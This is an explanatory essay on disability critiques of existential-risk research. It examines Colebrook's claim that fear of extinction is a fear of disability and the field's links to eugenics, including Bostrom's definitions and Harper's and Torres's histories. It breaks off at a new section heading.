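# Is concern about human extinction ableist? Disability critiques of existential risk and the case for preventing extinction

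## What are existential risk and ableism, and what is being alleged?

Existential risk is the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. A small academic field, Existential Risk Studies, investigates such risks and ways to reduce them, and many people in it think that hardly anything matters more. Some scholars of disability and of critical theory object that this concern is ableist. They argue that the fear of extinction is partly a fear of disability, that the humanity the field hopes to save is an able and intelligent one, and that ordinary human limits come to look like a disaster. *Lives worth living*, by the theorist Claire Colebrook (2018), treats extinction and disability together, and other critics have come to the subject from the history of eugenics and from risk research itself. Defenders of the field reply that extinction would kill every disabled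 person too. Whether that reply is enough depends on which of several objections a critic is making.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The term in its present sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they threaten, how badly each person would suffer and how probable they are. He divided the harms into endurable ones, from which the victims can recover, and terminal ones, which leave them either dead or "irreversibly crippled" in ways that radically reduce their chance of the life they aspire to. His examples of a terminal outcome for one person are death, permanent severe brain injury and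 a lifetime in prison. An existential risk is a terminal risk for humankind as a whole. So the founding paper already compares a species with a stunted future to a person with a brain injury, as well as to a person imprisoned for life.

Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the second half of the definition. A catastrophe that does not destroy everyone now counts as existential if it destroys the potential for "desirable future development". The word "desirable" matters because someone has to say which developments are desirable. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists three forms it could take: a world without humans, a world in which civilisation has collapsed and never recovers, or a world with its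 civilisation intact but stuck in some terrible form.

Two invented cases would both be existential catastrophes on Bostrom's account, though only the first involves human extinction. In the first, an engineered virus kills every human within a year. In the second, people live on for the billion years or so that Earth stays habitable, but with roughly the medicine, machines and lifespans of today. He calls the second case permanent stagnation, and more specifically "plateauing", because humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, by which he means a level of control over nature and economic output close to the maximum feasible.

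Ord's definition has the same implication if our potential is much greater than what we have now. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him granting that it may seem strange to call a merely disappointing future a catastrophe, and comparing such a future to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the loss may be permanent.

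One reason to define the concept this broadly is that, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, some outcomes would be about as bad as extinction but leave survivors. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and a climate so altered that Earth can support far fewer people. Survivors in most of these cases would know that something had gone wrong, but Convergence Analysis notes that a plateau could happen without anyone recognising it as a catastrophe. The broad definition can also cause confusion, because writers often say "existential risk" when they mean only the risk that everyone dies. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked, advised people to say "extinction risk" when they meant that.

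### Why longtermists put these risks first

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because most people who could ever live may live then. Its best-known argument for reducing existential risk has three steps, and Bostrom's 2013 paper gives the arithmetic.

The argument begins with the number of possible future people. Suppose Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustainably support a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) lives of about a century each. This is the most cautious of Bostrom's estimates, and it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With those included, his estimate rises to 10⁵² lives.

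A project might lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million. In most other settings, nobody would notice a change that small.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For this project it is 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives, which is a hundred times the value of saving a million people for certain. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone who acts from impersonal concern for humankind, although he offers this as a rule of thumb and allows that there are other moral ends.

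He openly assumes that a person's life usually has significant positive value, that the values of different lives add together, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. People reject each of these assumptions. Greaves observes that the enormous badness of extinction follows naturally if the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, but much less clearly if an outcome can be bad only by being bad for somebody. Another question is how far to trust very small probabilities of very large gains, which the reviewer of *The Precipice* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews counts among the urgent problems. The same reviewer describes other arguments of Ord's that do not depend on counting future people, such as that an existential catastrophe could make people who are alive now suffer and die, and that it would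 waste what earlier generations sacrificed to build. So a person can care a great deal about preventing extinction without being a longtermist.

### What counts as ableism

Ableism is treating disabled people, or lives with disability, as worth less, in belief or practice. Catalina Devandas-Aguilar, then the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, gave a fuller account in her report to the Human Rights Council, *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2019). She describes ableism as a value system that treats certain typical characteristics of body and mind as "essential for living a life of value". She attributes forced sterilisation, confinement in institutions and the refusal of medical treatment to this value system, and she also counts as ableist the assumption that disability is a misfortune that leads to suffering. Ableism in this sense doesn't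 require hostility, so a kind person who pities disabled people can hold ableist beliefs, as can a researcher who only wants to prevent human extinction.

Whether it is always a prejudice to think of disability as a misfortune depends on what disability is, and there are rival models of disability. A woman who uses a wheelchair, for example, might come to a public library with six steps at the door and no ramp.

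On the medical model, she is disabled because her legs do not work normally, and the proper remedy would be to cure them. Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023), in *We Have to Include Everyone*, add that people who think this way regard access measures such as ramps as a stop-gap until there is a cure. On the social model, the steps disable her. Her legs differ from most people's, and whoever designed the entrance assumed that visitors would have typical legs. If the library built a ramp, she would no longer be disabled there.

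Disabled activists in Britain developed the social model in the 1970s. It distinguishes impairment, a feature of someone's body or mind, from disability, the disadvantage that society imposes on people who have an impairment. Michael Oliver, one of the model's early advocates, even said that disability has "nothing to do with the body". Tremain (2024), in *Philosophy of Disability*, recounts that some critics within the disability movement complained that the model could not account for what it is like to live with an impairment. A ramp, for example, does not relieve pain. Tremain instead argues that the model still treats impairment as a natural fact, since only people who have an impairment, or are presumed to have one, count as disabled. In her view, impairment is itself a product of social power. Disability scholars who reject the medical model therefore do not all agree on what should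 replace it.

The mere-difference view holds that being disabled does not by itself make a person worse off. It is a claim about well-being, whereas the social model is a claim about what causes disablement. Suppose the library gets its ramp, and the town makes its buses, pavements and workplaces accessible too. Someone who holds the mere-difference view will say that the woman's disability alone gives no reason to think she is still worse off than she would be if she could walk. She may well have been worse off before the ramp, but because of the steps. A person could accept the social model for stairs and still doubt the mere-difference view for an impairment that brings constant fatigue, though in practice people often hold both views. Wells-Jensen and Beard, explaining the social model, write that it reclassifies impairments as mere "differences", and philosophers still disagree about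 whether that is right.

This bears on existential risk because of what some researchers include in humanity's potential. Bostrom counts the ability to modify and enhance human biology among the powers of a technologically mature civilisation. That sounds like an extension of medicine to a reader who holds the medical model, but a reader who holds the social model may ask who decided that human bodies were deficient.

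### Four different charges

The complaint that concern about extinction is ableist can be about the motive behind the concern, the definition of an existential catastrophe, the value that researchers give to disabled lives, or how they do their work. Critics often move between these charges within a page, but the charges are separate. A researcher could fear extinction for entirely decent reasons and still hold her seminar in a room that can only be reached by stairs.

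The charge about motive, which Colebrook makes, is that people who fear extinction are really afraid of disability, or of a humanity that has lost its abilities. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives a historical version, describing human extinction as a "hobbyhorse" of the eugenics movement, the campaign to improve populations by controlling who reproduces and who is born. To support the charge, critics would have to show either that people who imagine the end are frightened by the loss of ability and not simply by the deaths, or that today's researchers inherited their concern from eugenicists and did not reach it on other grounds. A belief with an ugly origin can still be true, so to weaken the case for preventing extinction, critics would also need a debunking argument, which shows that whatever caused the belief has no connection to whether it is true.

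*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises how the field defines existential risk. It argues that the dominant "techno-utopian approach" defines it by the loss of vast quantities of value, whereas most people would think of extinction. It also argues that this approach assumes transhumanism, the view that people may or should use technology to go beyond present human capacities. *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay in Umbau, likewise treats the idea of humanity's potential as central to longtermism, and denies that longtermism is just another name for caring about future generations. The disability version of the charge is that human limits themselves count as the catastrophe. Critics can point specifically to Bostrom's 2002 paper, in which one of the four kinds of existential disaster, the "crunch", is a future where human life continues but can never develop into a society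 of highly enhanced beings.

A critic would still have to show that the continuing limits make such a future a catastrophe, rather than the poverty or lost numbers that might accompany them. Ord needs separate treatment because he deliberately leaves open how possible futures determine our potential. If the critic succeeded, the argument would count against calling the billion-year plateau a catastrophe, but it would not yet apply to the virus. Schuster and Woods challenge the definition in a different way in *Endgame Philosophy*. They argue that although Bostrom classes genocide as a local risk, those who commit it mean to remove some ways of being human from the earth for good, which fits his own wording.

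The allegation about valuation is that the case for survival counts disabled lives for less. The sum above counts each of the 10¹⁶ lives as one, regardless of disability, so critics have to show where a discount enters. One candidate is Bostrom's remark, directly after giving the figure, that future lives could be considerably better than present ones, which are so often marred by disease, poverty, injustice and "various biological limitations". Another is his scale of severity, which puts a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life in the same top category, "crushing", as death. Neither passage mentions disability, so a reader can apply them to disabled people only by assuming that disability brings a low quality of life. The philosopher Joel Michael Reynolds, whose book Boston Review discusses, calls this kind of assumption the "ableist conflation", the presumption that disability comes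 along with pain and suffering or directly causes them. Critics have to show that longtermists make this assumption and that their conclusion would change without it.

Wells-Jensen and Beard are the main source for the charge about practice. They write that people in existential-risk circles seldom mention disability, and that disaster planners treat disabled people as needing rescue and never as rescuers. This charge depends first on facts about who takes part in research and planning. The absence of disabled people could by itself be an oversight, so critics also have to connect it with beliefs about what disabled people can do. Wells-Jensen and Beard further claim that the field would be better at reducing risk if it included disabled people, which evidence could support or refute. Unlike some of the other critics, they support the aim of preventing extinction, which they call "worthy",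 and want more people working on it.

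## Is the fear of extinction a fear of disability?

Colebrook, a literary theorist at Penn State University, wrote "Lives worth living: Extinction, persons, disability" and a companion chapter, *Extinguishing ability: How we became postextinction persons* (2018). This account of her argument rests on her essays, an interview and descriptions of her other work. In these sources she says a lot about who counts as human but very little about disability, so premise 3 below, which brings in disabled people, is a reconstruction that she might put differently.

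### From lives worth living to the fear of losing ability

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To ask whether humanity is worth saving is to ask which lives are worth living.
2. People usually answer by describing a rational and capable subject, who reasons, plans and takes responsibility for the future.
3. People who depend on others for these things, or who cannot do them, do not fit that description.
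4. So what people fear, when they fear extinction, is the loss of ability more than the loss of the species.

In *Unthinkable Extinction* (2019), Colebrook describes a habit of thought behind the first premise, which she calls anthropodicy. It defends humanity despite its history, much as a theodicy defends God despite the existence of evil. One of her main examples is Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where the archangel Michael shows Adam the misery to come and Adam says that people would do better never to be born. He recovers when he sees Noah, a man good enough for God to start another world from. So Adam accepts human existence because of what people may become. In the poem, Adam despairs just after seeing a hospital full of diseased people, some with epilepsy or "moon-struck madness". Colebrook does not mention the hospital, though it supports a link with disability better than anything in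 her essay.

The second premise depends on a special sense of the word "world". For Edmund Husserl and the philosophers who followed him, a person's world is the web of memories, expectations and shared meanings in which things make sense to her. Martin Heidegger said that a stone has no world and that an animal is poor in world. Colebrook traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, for whom a moral person acts as if she belonged to a community of rational beings who all give themselves the same law. This tradition implies, Colebrook writes, that someone with no sense of the whole could not truly count as a subject. She thinks the heroes of end-of-the-world films fight to save this kind of subject, more than the species or the planet.

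Her essay *Fragility, Globalism and the End of the World* traces the idea in the work of Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher who held that people become fully human through books, films and other records that connect them with the past and the future. On his view, someone who takes in less of these records becomes less human. Colebrook reports his complaint that infantilism, attention deficit disorder and stupidity are growing. This list includes a medical diagnosis among cultural failings, and it is about as close as the essay comes to discussing disability.

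Premise 3 applies this picture to disabled people, and it fits some of them much better than others. A woman who uses a wheelchair can reason about universal laws as well as Kant could. A man with a profound intellectual disability, who never plans further ahead than lunch, cannot, and if only such reasoning makes someone a subject then he is not one. The wheelchair user comes in by another route, if the capable subject also has to be self-sufficient. Colebrook criticises that ideal in her interview, where she asks why everyone drives a private car from a private block of land to a private office. Someone who needs help to get dressed cannot live up to it. (Nobody can, entirely, but most people can keep up appearances.)

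Colebrook bases the conclusion mostly on fiction. She points out that in the television series *The Walking Dead*, Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and Emily St. John Mandel's *Station Eleven*, people wander through what is left with no way to reach anyone beyond the horizon. She thinks zombies horrify audiences because they are "mere life without world or personhood". Her essay in the magazine Aeon, recommended by NextDraft's *In Conclusion*, extends the diagnosis beyond fiction. In the passage quoted by ArtsJournal's *We're Safer And More Powerful Than Ever In History*, she finds "an anxiety about losing the qualities that make us human" alongside all the proclamations about pandemics and mass extinction. In her book *Who Would You Kill to Save the World?* (2023), according to its distributor's description, she redefines "the world" as affluent Western society, and saving the world as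 preventing "us" from turning into the people we watch suffer.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, even if we accept everything so far. The premises are about how people justify saving humanity, while the conclusion is about what they feel, and the two can differ. A father who has just carried his daughter out of a burning house may tell a reporter that he did it because she had her whole life ahead of her and wanted to be a doctor, even though her career prospects were not why he ran in.

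Colebrook's own history of the subject also gives a reason to doubt premise 1. She compares *Blade Runner* (1982) with its sequel, *Blade Runner 2049*. The first film explored whether artificial people called replicants could share the human capacity to think. In the sequel, the miracle is birth. She takes this as a sign that people have stopped trying to show that humanity deserves to survive and now cling to their own kind. But someone who clings to her own kind doesn't need to ask which lives are worth living, and her own kind includes her disabled brother. A critic could answer that ability still matters in the sequel, since the standard for replicants is whether they can give birth without the technologies that often assist reproduction today. That is a fair reading of the film, but it doesn't show that people who are attached to other humans value them for their reasoning, as the argument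 requires.

### Two things called extinction

In *Extinction and the Anthropocene* (2022), an email interview for the journal *New Formations*, Bennett, Gilbert and colleagues asked Colebrook whether she was using "extinction" in two different ways. She replied that she was "deliberately being vague and confusing" about the difference between the end of the species and the end of a global sense of "us". The end that people fear, she said, is the end of the species "in a self-recognising form". She asked the interviewers to picture two circles, one containing every human who has ever lived and the other containing the humans who saw themselves as having rights that all other humans share. People who lived before the idea of human rights existed were members of the species but not part of "humanity" in this second sense.

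She uses one word for both because, she says, people who talk about saving humanity already conflate the two. Colebrook is more careful in *Losing the self?*, which lists three senses of extinction: the coming sixth mass extinction, the extinctions that humans have already caused in other species, and "self-extinction", in which we destroy what makes us human. The last could happen without anyone dying. Zylinska plays on a similar ambiguity in *The End of Man*. She explains that her title, which seems to mean the extinction of the species, also refers to the end of the white Christian man as the main subject of history.

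The four futures below make it easier to distinguish between the species, Colebrook's "humanity", and the abilities that most people have today.

| Future | The species | Self-recognising "humanity" | Typical abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills everyone | Ends | Ends | End |
| People live on in small wandering groups, without states, archives or distant communication | Survives | Ends | Mostly survive |
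| Everyone is born deaf, and cities, courts and universities carry on in sign languages | Survives | Survives | Hearing ends |
| Humans die out, and replicants with human memories carry on | Ends | Arguably survives | Survive |

The virus destroys everything at once, so a person's horror at it doesn't show which loss she minds. Her reactions to the other cases are more informative. If she cares about the species, the future with the replicants should upset her. If she cares about "humanity" in Colebrook's sense, she should dread the wandering groups and might accept the replicants. If her real fear is of disability, the future in which everyone is deaf should seem like a calamity to her, even though nobody has died and the universities are open.

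If "extinction" means the death of every human being, premises 1 to 3 don't rule out that people who praise rational subjects also mind everyone dying. Someone could hold a very snobbish view about which lives are best and still be terrified of the virus for ordinary reasons. If "extinction" instead means the end of self-recognising "humanity", the conclusion is much more plausible, but mainly because Colebrook has already described that humanity by its capacities, so losing it means losing abilities more or less by definition. Even then, many of those abilities belong to states and libraries rather than bodies, and the father and son in *The Road* can still walk for months after such institutions have collapsed.

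Her evidence from films has the same problem. She says that end-of-the-world stories, with the exception of Lars von Trier's *Melancholia*, tend to finish by restoring order. In *I Am Legend* a pocket of survivors holds the seeds of a new world, and in *2012* a few people escape on arks. So most of the stories she cites about the fear of extinction are ones in which humans do not go extinct. Colebrook would say that she expects this, since modern audiences find their own non-existence unthinkable and the films raise the possibility only to avert it. She may be right, but if a film that shows extinction expresses the fear and a film that avoids it represses the fear, no film could count against the theory. She also grants in *Fragility, Globalism and the End of the World* that part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that the hero of a disaster epic has to win.

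Colebrook's complaint about collapse remains after the separation. Some writers treat a future of scattered survivors as nearly as bad as a future with no one in it, and Colebrook can fairly ask what they think is so terrible about the survivors' lives. That question applies to the broad definition of existential catastrophe, but not to the virus.

Colebrook's own hopes depend on stopping the virus. In the interview she speaks warmly of stateless societies, networks of support and living with less, all of which need living people. Bennett and colleagues asked why accepting that this world will end should lead people to live well, "rather than to living very badly indeed". She answered by talking about institutions, saying that acceptance would shift attention away from saving the banks, the housing market and the stock market. They also raised the critic Timothy Clark's objection that it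 is hard to see the point of denouncing humanism except in the light of some preferable norms. Colebrook seems to have such norms. In *Unthinkable Extinction* she recommends compassion for beings, human or not, who may do nothing for the good of the whole, and that is a reason to keep them alive. She has continued to work on the question. According to *What's Wrong With Extinction?*, the Acid Horizon podcast that replayed her September 2024 talk, she urges people to think about extinction without putting human survival at the centre.

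### Whose world is ending?

If people fear the end of a way of life, it matters whose way of life it is. In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) examine popular and academic literature on human extinction, global catastrophic risk and ecological apocalypse, and ask whose world is said to be ending. Their subtitle contrasts "white apocalyptic visions" with the futurisms of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. *Apocalypse from Below* lists Mitchell and Chaudhury among those who warn that apocalyptic thinking produces authoritarian and discriminatory responses to the climate crisis.

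Colebrook argues that slavery and indentured labour imposed on other peoples the conditions that affluent audiences now imagine as the end of the world. European settlers in Australia brought their own agriculture to land they assumed nobody had touched, and she describes that colonisation as itself a form of climate change. The people who already lived there lost their world, and hardly anyone in Europe regarded that loss as an existential catastrophe.

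A disabled critic could make a similar point. Disaster films depict the end of the world as a time when people have to rely on whoever is nearby, cannot count on transport and do not know whether they can get into the next building. Many disabled people live with these conditions in ordinary life. If a film-maker uses them to show that life has lost its value, the film is insulting to disabled people.

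This is a good reason to suspect that people notice some losses and overlook others. It is weaker evidence of a fear of disability in particular, because the same audiences might fear losing many other things. Colebrook herself names several. In the interview she connects the idea of the human with capitalism, imperialism and anti-Blackness, and the description of her 2023 book also calls post-apocalyptic cinema white, heteronormative and individualist. A viewer who dreads the world of *The Road* may dread poverty, hunger or the loss of the police. To show that viewers fear disability in particular, a critic would need to find a reaction that those other fears do not explain.

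"The end of the world" can also refer to something that isn't frightening. Colebrook and her interviewers return to Aimé Césaire's line, quoted by Frantz Fanon, that the end of the world is the only thing worth beginning. Césaire meant the colonial world. *Apocalypse from Below* notes that some political theorists have recently tried to reclaim the apocalypse from its critics. None of this requires anyone to die out. A scientist who stops an engineered virus isn't defending colonialism, since she saves people who might want to end it as well as people who don't.

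### The fear of a body out of control

The philosopher Susan Wendell connects disability to fear. In a passage that Reynolds and Landre quote in *Ableism and Ageism*, she says that people who are not disabled fail to identify with disabled people because of something stronger than a difference in bodies. In her account, people look down on bodily pain and on the loss of bodily control, and they pity both, but their strongest response is fear. She thinks that individuals feel this fear and that it also runs deep in the culture. She adds that ordinary life is organised as if everyone were either strong and healthy or completely disabled and unable to take part.

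Wendell's claim could explain why Colebrook's examples affect audiences. A zombie is a human body that nobody is controlling. If people already fear such bodies, a film-maker who wants to suggest the end of humanity will naturally use them. But in that passage Wendell is explaining how people respond to disability, and she doesn't mention extinction. To connect the two, a critic has to show that the fear of bodies out of control also contributes to worry about an asteroid.

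Reynolds and Landre give two cases from Reynolds's family. His grandfather Jack loved and accepted a grandson with multiple disabilities. Yet when lung disease made it dangerous for Jack to walk unaided, he refused an electric scooter for quite a while because of his beliefs about independence. After he finally gave in, he soon liked the scooter because he could travel a mile or more from the house again. Reynolds's other grandfather, Dave, a construction worker who prized his independence, had a stroke that paralysed half his body. Dave saw his dependence as devastation and in many respects wanted to die, especially in the first weeks.

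Dave's case is strong evidence that the fear Wendell describes is real. But it also complicates the argument about extinction, because his fear of dependence conflicted with his fear of death. If worry about human extinction were fundamentally a fear of disability, we would expect some people who worry about extinction to prefer it to a future in which everyone was severely disabled, as Dave for a time preferred death to his condition. Someone who wants humanity to survive in whatever bodies it has is motivated by something other than a fear of disability.

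Jack's case shows that a man can dread a change in himself without looking down on people who have always lived that way. Reynolds and Landre call such changes ability transitions, and they argue that the difficulty of a transition, such as becoming paraplegic, doesn't imply that the life after it is bad. This distinction gives people who fear a collapse a decent defence. They may fear the year in which the hospitals close and the insulin runs out without thinking that the survivors' grandchildren would have lives not worth living. But the distinction doesn't excuse prejudice. Reynolds thinks that Jack's resistance came from ableist assumptions, and that his life improved when he dropped them.

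### Fearing death while depending on others

The simplest reply to the argument is that people can fear death without fearing dependence. A woman who has used a ventilator since childhood and has carers with her day and night might read about engineered viruses and be afraid that she, her carers and everybody else will die. She can't be afraid of becoming dependent, because she already is, and it would be odd to tell her that she is secretly afraid of people like herself. If the fear of death is enough to explain her concern, a critic needs some reason to think that it is not enough to explain the same concern in an Oxford researcher.

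A stronger reply starts from Reynolds and Landre's point that anyone who lives long enough will experience disability, so wanting a long life means wanting a life with impairment in it. The same holds for a species. Anyone who wants humanity to last another million years must accept that it will include disabled people, unless they expect medicine or selection to prevent that. Some people do expect this, and critics have good reason to ask about it. But on ordinary assumptions, a longer human future means many more disabled people.

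Defenders reply that extinction would kill disabled people too. This is true, and it answers anyone who thinks that preventing extinction benefits only non-disabled people, but it doesn't show much about motives. A shipowner might order a rescue to save his cargo, and the third-class passengers would be saved too. A critic can accept that disabled people would benefit from preventing extinction and still wonder whether anyone was thinking of them.

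Colebrook's essays offer little evidence about whether the particular people who worry about extinction are motivated by a fear of disability. She describes Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a Cambridge centre for climate repair as bent on enhancing humanity and "maximizing intelligence", and says that their titles imply this. Her note cites the institute's home page and a news article. A research institute's name is poor evidence of what its staff fear. Her interviewers asked whom she meant by the "we" who supposedly cannot face extinction, and whether a Harvard philosopher and a Bangladeshi peasant with five children would face it in the same way. She agreed that the word needs qualifying and said that one could limit the inability historically and politically. A claim about what certain modern, affluent people cannot bear to think is more defensible than a claim about everyone,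 but it needs evidence about those people.

A critic might reply that the study of culture was never meant to establish what writers feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Disability Theory* quotes Julie Avril Minich's view that the field should scrutinise "normative ideologies" in support of justice for people with stigmatised bodies and minds. A text can contain an ideology whatever its author felt when she wrote it. If a definition of humanity excludes people who never plan more than a few hours ahead, a reader can establish that from the text. This is a better argument than the one about fear. It supports the claim that some writing about extinction contains an ableist ideal, and texts are the right evidence for that claim, but it doesn't explain why anyone fears extinction.

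### What would show a fear of disability

A psychologist could turn the four futures in the table into a survey and ask existential-risk researchers, people of similar age and education in other jobs, and disabled people in both groups how bad each future would be. If the thesis about fear is right, the researchers will rate the deaf future as a disaster, perhaps almost as bad as the virus, and will be more alarmed by it than the comparison group. If they rate it about the same as the present and see only the futures in which everyone dies as disasters, that would be evidence against the thesis.

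The description of a deaf world should say that its inhabitants are as healthy and content as people are now, since respondents may otherwise assume that they are miserable. It should also say that they were born deaf, because respondents who imagine everyone losing their hearing overnight will be rating an ability transition. If the researchers still rated that future as terrible with both points stated, the critics would have a result that fear of death, hunger or poverty does not explain.

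Researchers may know what they are supposed to say about disability, so asking them to make a choice could reveal more than asking them for a rating. Suppose they have to pick one of two shelters, each of which would certainly preserve the species. The first holds a thousand people selected for intelligence and health. The second holds fifteen hundred people chosen at random, including some who need daily care. The question must specify that both groups would rebuild equally well, because otherwise a preference for the first shelter might be a practical judgement about survival. Anyone who still picks the first shelter, at the loss of five hundred lives, cares about something besides the number of people saved.

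A psychologist could also test whether people who especially fear becoming dependent worry more about extinction, after controlling for their general fear of death. A link would be suggestive, although anxious people may simply worry about everything. The evidence would be stronger if people who lost their fear of dependence, as Jack did when he got used to the scooter, then worried less about extinction.

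The best evidence about the field's founders would be letters, early drafts, and interviews about what first drew them to the subject. Colebrook's account would be hard to fit to a researcher who became interested after a friend died or after reading about nuclear winter, and much easier to fit to one who came to the subject through older writers on the decline of human quality.

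## Does the field carry on the eugenic fear of decline?

The older writers who worried about the decline of human quality were mostly eugenicists. The statistician Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 from the Greek for "well born". The bioethicist Rosemarie Garland-Thomson points out that long before Galton, people had tried to shape populations by controlling who reproduces. Galton's followers added the prediction that a country would decline if it didn't do this.

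### How a population was supposed to decay

The eugenic forecast was roughly that average ability would fall with each generation until too few capable people were left to run a modern society. Eugenicists believed that children inherit their ability from their parents and that people with less ability have more children. They argued that many of those children would have died in earlier times, but that medicine and charity now kept them alive. They called this kind of decline "dysgenic".

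*Longtermism and Eugenics*, a primer by the philosopher Émile Torres in Truthdig, describes two eugenic remedies for the feared decline. Positive eugenics encouraged people with desirable traits to have more children, for example through the "better baby" and "fitter family" contests of early twentieth-century America. Negative eugenics tried to stop other people from having children, especially those eugenicists called "idiots", "morons", "imbeciles" or "feeble-minded", often on the basis of an IQ test.

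Intellectual disability was the central case because "ability" in this forecast mostly meant intelligence. The category was also easy to widen. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* lists the grounds on which governments judged people unfit to reproduce, including alcoholism, unemployment, criminality, religion and poverty, as well as low IQ, disability and mental illness. An official who wanted to stop a poor woman from having children could call her feeble-minded, and the theory would apply to her. International Socialism's *From eugenics to scientific racism* names the economist John Maynard Keynes and William Beveridge, architect of the British welfare state, among the respectable supporters of eugenics. It counts women, people with learning difficulties and other disabled people as the principal victims.

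California had one of the largest sterilisation programmes. Between 1909 and 1979, when it repealed its law, the state sterilised about 20,000 people against their will. It deemed these people "feeble minded", according to an article from the University of Fribourg. According to Truthdig's primer, the Nazis studied the programme in the hope of copying it.

### From the eugenicists to existential risk

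Tyler Austin Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, traces a line from these people to today's researchers in an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books. He starts with Darwin, who explained extinction as the result of slow, ordinary changes. If species die out this way, people can foresee their own extinction and plan against it. Many British intellectuals concluded that the main danger to humanity was its own breeding. The physician Caleb Saleeby declared in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world".

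Harper's best examples come from the 1920s and 1930s. In *Daedalus* (1923), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which growing embryos outside the womb had saved civilisation from "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". In 1926 Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory, asked in the title of an essay whether eugenics could solve the decay of civilisations. The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics "humanity will gradually destroy itself".

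Most of these writers feared for a civilisation, a nation or a social class, and few feared that everyone would die. Charles Bond, a doctor who gave the Galton Lecture in 1928, even said that people should "welcome the extinction of the degenerate race", by which he meant the poor. So Harper's history is closer to the broad idea of existential catastrophe than to human extinction.

Harper has good evidence about how one historian close to the field has told its story. His essay reviews *X-Risk* (2020) by Thomas Moynihan, whom he calls the Future of Humanity Institute's informal in-house historian. Moynihan treats Haldane as a pioneer and describes his eugenics as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution", but the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages. This serious omission shows that someone near the field has sanitized its forerunners. It does not show that those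 forerunners influenced Bostrom when he defined existential risk in 2002, rather than just having similar ideas.

A more direct link is Julian Huxley, who presided over the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 and gave transhumanism its name. (The Fribourg article dates the word to 1951, while Globaia, an educational site, gives the more usual 1957.) Harper thinks Huxley had left his fear of dysgenic collapse behind by the late 1940s, when he was speaking about atomic bombs, but the Fribourg article quotes him telling a symposium in 1962 that "our present civilization is becoming dysgenic". The movement that took up Huxley's word included Bostrom, the founder of existential-risk research, who later wrote most of the World Transhumanist Association's list of frequently asked questions. But on Globaia's dates the movement only began in the late 1980s, and people can adopt a word without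 adopting the beliefs of the person who coined it.

The field also grew out of concerns unrelated to heredity. Bostrom dates the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic test, when some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he says the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War later created a much greater one. Harper himself begins with an article Bostrom published in 1999 on the Doomsday argument, which tries to estimate from probability alone how many people will ever live.

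Some of the similarities are still uncomfortable. In 1926 the philosopher Anthony Ludovici wrote that "the survival of human life in a desirable form" was at stake in "eugenic mating". The phrase resembles the "desirable future development" in Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk. Ludovici also wanted to replace birth control with some form of legal infanticide, so he and Bostrom plainly didn't want the same future. The resemblance is a good reason to ask what "desirable" means in Bostrom's definition, but it isn't evidence that he got the idea from Ludovici.

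Harper calls the aims of today's researchers "laudable" and says he doesn't want to paint them as villains. He also calls it hyperbolic to claim, as Torres had, that Bostrom's philosophy contains everything needed for a genocidal catastrophe. But he argues that nobody can take existential risk seriously without confronting where ideas about preventing it came from.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a stronger claim in *The TESCREAL bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024). "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. The paper is about the drive to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with very broad abilities, and relates to extinction research only through the movements they share. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind that drive are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of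 the twentieth century", and that "as a result" discriminatory attitudes, including ableism, remain widespread among the people involved.

The causal claim in "as a result" needs its own evidence. Ableism is common in universities and technology companies with no eugenic ancestry, so finding it among AI developers or longtermists doesn't show that they inherited it from eugenics. A critic would want to show that people in these movements hold ableist views more often than similar people outside them. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes the seven movements as a "loosely connected group of beliefs" and doubts that the label is informative. If the connection is that loose, a fact about one movement's origins doesn't automatically count against the other six.

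Torres's Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* also reports a 1996 email in which Bostrom, then 23, told a transhumanist mailing list that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. When he learned in 2023 that the email was about to become public, he apologised, called his use of the slur "repulsive", and left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. The email is appalling, and it is fair evidence of how Bostrom thought about intelligence and race at the time. But it doesn't mention disability or extinction, so a critic still needs to look at what he wrote about existential risk.

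### The entry on "dysgenic pressures"

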